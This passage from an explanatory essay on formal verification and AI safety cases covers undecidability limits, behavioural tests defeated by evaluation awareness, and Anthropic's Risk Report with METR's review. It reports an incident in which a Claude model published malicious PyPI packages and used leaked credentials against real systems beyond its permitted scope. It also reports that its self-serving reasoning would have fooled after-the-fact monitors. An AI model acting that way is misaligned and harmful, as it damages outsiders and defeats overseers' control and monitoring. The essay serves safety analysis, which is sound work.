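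A commenter on Dickson's post points out that Dalrymple and colleagues also proposed a much narrower goal, a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. That requires a proof about a machine and a list of sequences, and doesn't require simulating bodies. This is a fair point, but the narrower guarantee doesn't cover a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

Dickson says supporters of provable safety hope to guarantee a 0% failure rate. Agustín Martinez Suñe replies that a specification can instead set an acceptable probability of harm. This goal is more realistic, but the calculated probability is only as reliable as the world model.

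Another of Dickson's objections is harder to answer. A customer who receives a proof about an online chatbot can't tell whether it describes the chatbot they are using. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, accepts that this problem needs more work. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), she suggests adapting methods from cryptography and supply-chain security.

### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

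Ammann directs a programme, also called *Safeguarded AI*, at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's actions.

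In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have funded a specialised machine-learning team. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected many of the necessary abilities to appear soon in ordinary frontier models. ARIA moved £18 million into tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. According to Ammann, timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely.

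The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading example was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that control power grids and water systems. Software is a sensible place to start because much of its environment is also software, which a model can describe exactly.

Some critics had already singled out this part of the plan as useful. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds welcomes the use of AI to build verified software, but doesn't think it can replace work on AI safety. A commenter on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* considers most of the plan impractical, but thinks the software security part is worth keeping.

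### No method works for every program

Several papers from 2026 argue that mathematics limits what anyone can verify. Two of them rely on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this question for every program.

Suppose we had a perfect safety checker. For any program M, we could write a second program that runs M without any outside effect and then does something forbidden. The second program is safe exactly when M never stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem.

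*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Rice's theorem, which extends this argument to every property of input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. If an AI system can be any program, no verifier can always determine correctly whether it has such a property. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic also leaves some true statements unprovable, and Gumbau Mezquita argues that these include statements about safety.

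Restricting the question to finite machines doesn't help if one method has to cover all of them. For any program, one can write a logical sentence that describes a complete run ending in a halt. The sentence is true in some finite structure if and only if the program halts. This implies Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no algorithm can list all the sentences that are true in every finite structure. For one fixed structure, the question is decidable but PSPACE-hard, so all known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

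Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying system, whether it will still be safe after its next change, and concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be certified to stay safe. This conclusion is too strong as a claim about individual systems. If a fixed override opens the dam's gate whenever the level passes 900, the network behind it can rewrite itself every day without affecting the proof. Gumbau Mezquita rightly counts such containment as a loss of generality, though the dam's operator would probably welcome it.

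The paper also argues that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because an adequate supervisor would be just as general and therefore just as hard to verify. This argument is weak when the supervisor only checks proofs, because a proof checker can be a very simple program.

### A gatekeeper for programs written by AI

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads a program written by an AI agent and decides whether it may run. The theorem assumes that:

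- programs can express any computation and run for as long as they like;
- the rules concern only visible behaviour;
- every approval or refusal needs finite evidence that a machine can check.

The gatekeeper can confirm any violation of the rule "never open the safe" by running the program until the safe opens, but no rulebook can approve every program that obeys the rule and none that break it. Rules requiring that a program's published output not depend on a secret, or that the program eventually answer every request, are harder still. For each of these, no rulebook can identify exactly the programs that comply or exactly those that don't.

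The proof again uses programs that solve a puzzle before they act. One of Pérez-Acle's example programs searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open problem when the paper appeared.

Any rulebook that approves only safe programs fails to approve some safe program about as long as the rulebook itself. That program searches for evidence that would lead the rulebook to approve it, and does something unsafe only if it finds some. If the search succeeded, the rulebook would approve an unsafe program. Because the rulebook approves only safe programs, the search never succeeds, so the program is safe but never approved.

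If a program is limited to T steps, the gatekeeper can answer the question by running it for that long. But a checker that is always right can't be much faster in the worst case, because a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts.

Such cases are rare among ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught all the known violations. This is less reassuring if the program comes from an AI agent trying to get past the gatekeeper.

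A gatekeeper can still be useful if it is allowed to reject some safe programs. Linux has one for eBPF programs, which run inside its kernel. This gatekeeper admits the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest.

### Complexity and provability

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, tries to derive a limit from the amount of information in a single case. Let x encode an input, the system's output and a policy, and let P(x) mean that the output complies with the policy. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Hasan assumes that the verifier is a formal theory that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list. The theorem is that, for all sufficiently large n, the theory can't prove

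P(x) and K(x) > n

for any x.

Suppose a formal system could prove that K(x) > n for some string x and some large n. A short program could then search the system's proofs until it found one of this form, and print that x. The program needs a fixed amount of code plus about log n bits to store n. For large n this is far less than n, which contradicts K(x) > n.

The proof is sound, but it doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. The obstacle is proving that x is complex, which isn't necessary to show that an action is safe. A record from the dam might be extremely complex because it includes a million random sensor readings, but checking that the level was 920 and the release was 55 still takes one line. If a program that always finishes can check a policy, an ordinary formal theory can prove every compliant case by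 writing out the calculation.

Some policies, such as the rule that a piece of code must never open the safe, have no such check. Some compliant cases then cannot be proved compliant, but this follows from the halting problem without reference to complexity.

Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each action. That wouldn't help if the conclusion were right, because a fixed checker still couldn't accept some of the proofs. The recommendation is good anyway. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) describes how an AI agent could attach a short certificate showing that an action satisfies a formal policy. The recipient could check the certificate without trusting the agent or repeating the computation.

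### What tests alone cannot distinguish

Somebody who can only observe a system's behaviour faces a different limit, which more computing power doesn't remove. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls it normative indistinguishability. The theorem assumes that:

- testers see only a finite set of interactions;
- the system may respond to cues that it is being tested;
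- two hypotheses about its aims predict the same behaviour in every tested interaction but different behaviour elsewhere.

These tests can't determine which hypothesis is true. Every transcript has the same probability under both hypotheses, so any score calculated from the transcripts has the same distribution under each.

The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from the third assumption, and whether that assumption holds depends on the system. It holds for the 20-input function with a rare flip until a tester tries one of the two inputs that trigger the flip. It fails for the networks that find the largest of four numbers, because Gross and colleagues tested them on every possible input. To show that it can hold for a language model, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation. The model's behaviour changed when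 the prompt signalled this less directly.

Santos-Grueiro also gives a bound that is more useful in practice. If the inputs contain I nats of information about whether the system is in a test or in real use, the probability of any action can differ between the two by at most √(2I). When I is 0.005, the difference is at most 10 percentage points, so making tests realistic is worth the effort. However, the bound applies to an average over inputs. A password that appears in one real conversation in a million and never in a test adds almost nothing to I, yet the model could misbehave every time the password appears.

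The theorem doesn't apply to a verifier that can read the model's weights.

### One network and a limited set of inputs

None of these theorems rules out a proof about one network on a limited set of inputs. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN already produce such proofs for image classifiers, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a single fixed, finite system can be verified.

Melo and colleagues argued in *Scientific Reports* in 2025 that developers can avoid undecidability by building AI systems that always halt. A language model without outside tools already halts if its operator limits the length of its answer, because each token takes a bounded amount of computation.

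Gumbau Mezquita replies that a guarantee must also cover whatever a self-modifying system turns into. But a computer with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states. If the system keeps its own code in that memory, rewriting the code only moves the computer from one of these states to another. The reply therefore holds for a system that can acquire more hardware, but not for one confined to a fixed machine.

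Halting makes verification possible in principle, but it can still take an enormous amount of computation. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about programs with m bits of memory needs on the order of 2^m steps for some of them. A language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has more than 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, so trying them all is impossible in practice.

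A verifier can avoid trying every input by using the network's structure, but this can also be hard. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a proof that verifying even simple properties of one idealised type of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. Like the results on the complexity of explanations, this one describes the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to verify.

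### Trying to specify "does not deceive the user"

Better verifiers would make proofs easier to produce, but somebody still has to write down what to prove. Suppose a customer asks a used-car dealer's chatbot whether a car has ever been damaged, and the chatbot is also given the car's record, which shows an accident. The dealer wants a proof that the chatbot won't deceive anyone. The table gives four possible requirements for its answers.

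| Requirement | Deceptive answer that passes | Honest answer that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every statement is true | "It passed its last inspection without a fault" | A sincere "no" about a car whose record omits an accident |
| The chatbot believes every statement | "It passed its last inspection without a fault" | "It has done 50,000 miles", as a round figure for 48,731 |
| The customer's beliefs become no less accurate | An evasive reply to someone who already assumes there was no accident | "It had a minor accident", to someone who then imagines a bent frame |
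| The answer contains "This car has been in an accident" | The required sentence, then "but we have to say that about every car" | "Another car hit it from behind in 2024" |

To check the first requirement, a verifier would need a formal test of truth for anything the chatbot might say. Such a test is feasible for the mileage, which is in the record, but not for "a lovely car to drive". Even a perfect test would pass statements that are true but misleading. Dickson makes the same point about authentic photographs presented out of context.

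The second requirement needs a reliable way to read a model's beliefs, which Dalrymple and colleagues say is difficult for opaque models. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a "falsehood" neuron and didn't find one. A verifier could prove something about the output of a probe, but the proof would apply to the model's beliefs only if the probe measured them.

The third requirement needs a model of the customer's mind. One commenter on Ammann's reply to critics asks how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology. If the world model lets customers draw any conclusion from any answer, no answer is provably safe. If it allows only reasonable conclusions, someone has to define "reasonable", and a manipulative chatbot could exploit the ways real customers are unreasonable.

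Only the fourth requirement can be given to a verifier as it stands. The answer must contain a particular string of characters for every question in a stated set and every record that shows an accident. But this is only a proxy for honesty, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can stop matching the real goal once a system optimises for it. If the dealer trains the chatbot to sell as many cars as possible while meeting the requirement, the chatbot may well learn to add something like "but we have to say that about every car". One of Gabbay's certificates could prove that the answer contains the required string, but Gabbay notes that such a certificate doesn't show that the specification is right.

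The dealer could get a more useful proof by specifying a weaker property. If the chatbot also takes the commission on each car as input, the specification could require its answer to stay the same whatever the commission is, with any randomness held fixed. This applies Pérez-Acle's rule about secrets to the commission. A verifier could compare two copies of the network that receive different commissions, much as Hadad and colleagues compared a circuit with the full model. The proof would rule out lies that depend on the commission, but a chatbot that hid every accident regardless of the commission would still pass.

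## A developer's claim that misalignment risk is low

AI developers already make much broader claims than the used-car dealer's, without proofs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of 15 July 2026. In February it had called this risk "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The main worry is that a model with access to an organisation's systems could tamper with them in ways that later lead to great harm, for example by altering the results of safety research.

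On 20 October, METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, though it redacted nothing.

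### How the argument fits together

Anthropic considers three kinds of misalignment that might arise in training: the kind it has already observed, unnoticed severe misalignment that would affect a model's behaviour in almost every situation, and severe misalignment that appears only in particular situations. For each kind, the risk is roughly the probability that the misalignment exists, multiplied by the harm it would do if nothing stopped it and by the probability that the safeguards fail.

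Known misalignment certainly exists, so the argument that its risk is low depends on the other two factors. For pervasive, unnoticed misalignment, the argument depends mostly on the first factor, how likely it is to exist. Anthropic considers such misalignment very unlikely, but thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if it did exist.

Much of this depends on the first of the report's eight claims, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A model with such capabilities could deliberately undermine oversight without leaving evidence, so the absence of evidence of severe misalignment is a good sign only if the models lack those capabilities.

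Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 95% chance the models lack covert capabilities. If they do lack them, the probability of hidden misalignment is 1% and the safeguards would miss it 10% of the time, so the risk is 0.1%. If they have covert capabilities, the two figures are 20% and 90%, so the risk is 18%. The overall risk is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 18%, or about 1%, and nine-tenths of it comes from the case where the models have covert capabilities. Averaging each factor separately and then multiplying would give only 0.27%, because that calculation treats two failures with a common cause as independent.

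### Limited capabilities

The reason that persuaded METR's reviewers weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic lists two related limitations: its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and the relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with access to extensive non-public data, covers the risks of AI doing AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

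A proof of limited capability would have to set an upper bound on what a model can achieve. Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on accuracy, and the same approach could in principle give upper bounds. But "undermining oversight", unlike "finding the largest of four numbers", has no exact definition, and a model can do more once it has new tools or works with other agents.

A narrower statement might be easier to prove. A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can carry out before it has to write intermediate results as text, where a monitor can read them. A proof that planning a certain kind of sabotage takes more steps than that would show that the model could not plan it without writing some of the steps down. But proving that a task has no shortcut is among the hardest problems in complexity theory. The proof would also not show whether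 a monitor would understand what the model wrote.

### Behavioural tests

Anthropic gives four grounds for thinking that severe, pervasive misalignment has not gone unnoticed:

- its experience with earlier models, which makes such misalignment "unlikely";
- its experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, which make it "somewhat unlikely";
- the training that these particular models received, which also makes it "somewhat unlikely";
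- its assessment of the finished models' alignment, which makes it "unlikely".

Together, these grounds are supposed to make it "very unlikely". Combining weaker grounds into a stronger one is legitimate if they can fail separately. But the first and last could fail together, because if a model hid its aims from one round of tests, its predecessors might have done the same.

The tests are also less informative if a model can tell that it is being tested. METR (2026) raised this problem in its review of Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, where it mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. By the rule of three, n clean tests put the failure rate below about 3/n. If the tests reveal only a share s of failures, the bound rises to 3/(sn), but nobody knows s for a model that might be hiding its failures. For 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.03% if the tests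 reveal every failure and 3% if they reveal one in a hundred.

A verifier could help with one part of this by comparing two copies of a model given the same task, one with a sign that the task is a test and one without, and proving that both take the same action. This is the property suggested for the car dealer's chatbot, with the sign of a test replacing the commission. Even if verifiers could handle a model of this size, the proof would cover only the signs that someone had listed. A realistic task that takes a model hours contains thousands of details that might suggest a test, and nobody can list them all.

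### Told that the internet was not there

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises, built by an outside partner, in which the model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

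The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5, one of the two models that the Risk Report's misalignment section focuses on. The model tried to get an email account, but signing up required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. When that failed, it used a free disposable email service. It then opened an account on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, using that address, and published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a real security vendor's database.

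An isolated test can't harm outsiders, whatever the model does. A one-line proof of this would have been valid but useless, because the test was not isolated. The description of the world was wrong, as it was in the example of the dam and the storm.

Anthropic's first explanation, in July, was that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written this in its reasoning. In September Anthropic withdrew the explanation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. Researchers had rerun the model from points in the transcript while editing the evidence it saw. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change what it did, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

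When other instances of the same model were shown each piece of evidence without the preceding transcript, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and calls this biased reasoning. It also identifies a second problem, recklessness, which is a willingness to do harm in order to finish a task.

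Better isolation would have prevented these incidents, as Anthropic points out, but it doesn't fix the behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorised actions.

The incidents are consistent with the Risk Report's conclusion, since the damage was far from catastrophic and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task. But they weaken one of the reasons for it, because the audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Nobody had tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. In a replica built afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, though they always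 stated first that the environment was simulated, which was true of the replica.

The search for further cases was also incomplete. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That scan missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access, and the fourth incident was among them. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

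### Monitoring

In its case for monitoring, the Risk Report argues that a misaligned model would probably attempt harm many times, that many of these attempts would happen where Anthropic is watching, that the monitors would probably catch at least one, and that staff would then stop the rest. This applies to harm that can be undone, but if the first attempt causes irreversible harm, catching the second may be too late.

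If a monitor catches half of all attempts and its mistakes are independent, the probability that it misses ten out of ten is (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has a justification that gets past the monitor every time. Then the probability of missing every attempt is at least 10%, however many attempts the model makes.

The Mythos 5 incident shows that this can happen. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed this incident because the reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. They caught the other incidents they were tested on. Monitors that can block an action as it happens caught these behaviours reliably. Separately, examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of the Risk Report made Jurkovic and colleagues think its monitoring was weaker than the public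 evidence suggested.

Proofs look more practical for a monitoring system than for the model itself, because much of the system is ordinary software. Given a list of assumptions like the one published for seL4, one could prove that no command runs until the monitor has approved it, or that a sandbox has no route to the internet. Neither proof would show that the monitor's judgements are right.

A developer could also keep the monitor from reading the model's excuses, which would guarantee that they have no direct effect on it. The instances that saw the evidence without the preceding transcript were better at judging it, which suggests that such a monitor might have noticed the Mythos 5 attack. It would do worse when the model's reasoning openly reveals a harmful plan, so a developer would probably also want a monitor that reads the reasoning.

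### The dispute over evidence from inside the model

Anthropic also examined the models' internal activations. In some cases, the activations weakly suggested that Mythos 5's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or overstated its confidence. The experiments with edited transcripts gave much clearer evidence, and they require only the ability to rerun the model.

A certificate would probably not have made the internal evidence stronger. Researchers could use exact methods for sparse probes to find the few neurons that best indicate whether the model takes its environment to be real, and prove that no other set of that size fits the examples better. But the examples need labels for what the model believed, and those beliefs are in dispute. Labelling the examples by whether the environment was in fact real would produce a probe for the evidence available to the model, and Mythos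 5 disregarded plenty of such evidence.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people need to be able to look inside very capable models before relying on them. The best argument for this view is that Santos-Grueiro's limit on behavioural tests doesn't apply to someone who can read the weights.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the 2023 study of sparse probes, replied in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that he doesn't expect either interpretability or behavioural testing to detect deception with high reliability. Interpretability tools leave part of a model's computation unexplained, so failing to find deception is weak evidence that there is none. Nanda still considers the tools worth having as one of several layers of defence.

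The evidence so far favours Nanda on what current tools can do. Sparse autoencoders miss features, and the circuits that have proofs come from networks with a few dozen parts. But his argument doesn't remove the limit on behavioural tests, so internal evidence may be both indispensable in the long run and too weak to settle a case today.

Transparency should not be the deciding test for deployment. An opaque model may be safe to use if it does a narrow job on an isolated machine, and a transparent model may have a dangerous ability that anyone can see.

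### A proof as one piece of a safety case

Engineers in other industries have long combined such different kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree. The top is a goal, such as "this AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact". Narrower goals and the reasoning that connects them are below it, and the evidence is at the bottom.

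One narrower goal in the sample case by Feakins and colleagues is to control the risk of deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' aims. One proposed piece of evidence is an interpretability result showing that in fewer than X% of examples, the model recognised it was being evaluated. The developer would fill in X.

A proof could take the same place in the tree. The table sketches how such a proof might support the claim that a cybersecurity exercise cannot affect outside systems.

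| What has to hold | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The firewall's rules let no traffic out | machine-checked proof |
| The running firewall uses those rules | automatic comparison before each exercise |
| No other route to the internet exists | inspection, and attempts to connect from inside |
| Staff stop the exercise if a check fails | records of drills |

The proof covers only the first row, and a misconfiguration like the one in Anthropic's exercises would invalidate the second or third. Writing out the tree shows that those rows need separate evidence.

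Feakins and colleagues insist that evidence can't support a claim without an argument connecting the two. They criticise a published safety case for attaching test results directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Attaching an optimality certificate for a probe to the claim "this model is not deceptive" would be the same mistake. They are also sceptical about proofs for general-purpose neural networks, since people have long doubted that formal methods are practical even for simpler software.

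Their main complaint is that AI safety cases tend to start when the model is finished. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they passed test flights. The Risk Report partly meets this standard, since one of its grounds concerns how the models were trained. Safety engineers also record the risks that remain and name someone responsible for accepting them. That record could include the unproved assumptions behind a certificate.

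Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks the field is not ready to verify safety cases. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. This is a serious obstacle for proofs in particular, because a proof needs an exact statement to start from. Cotra would rather have outside investigators form hypotheses, look for evidence in many different ways and publish as much of it as possible. But safety cases and open investigation can help each other, since a safety case shows which evidence is missing, and the evidence may show that the case had the wrong goals. Anthropic has published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so outside researchers can check the company's account of the model's reasoning.
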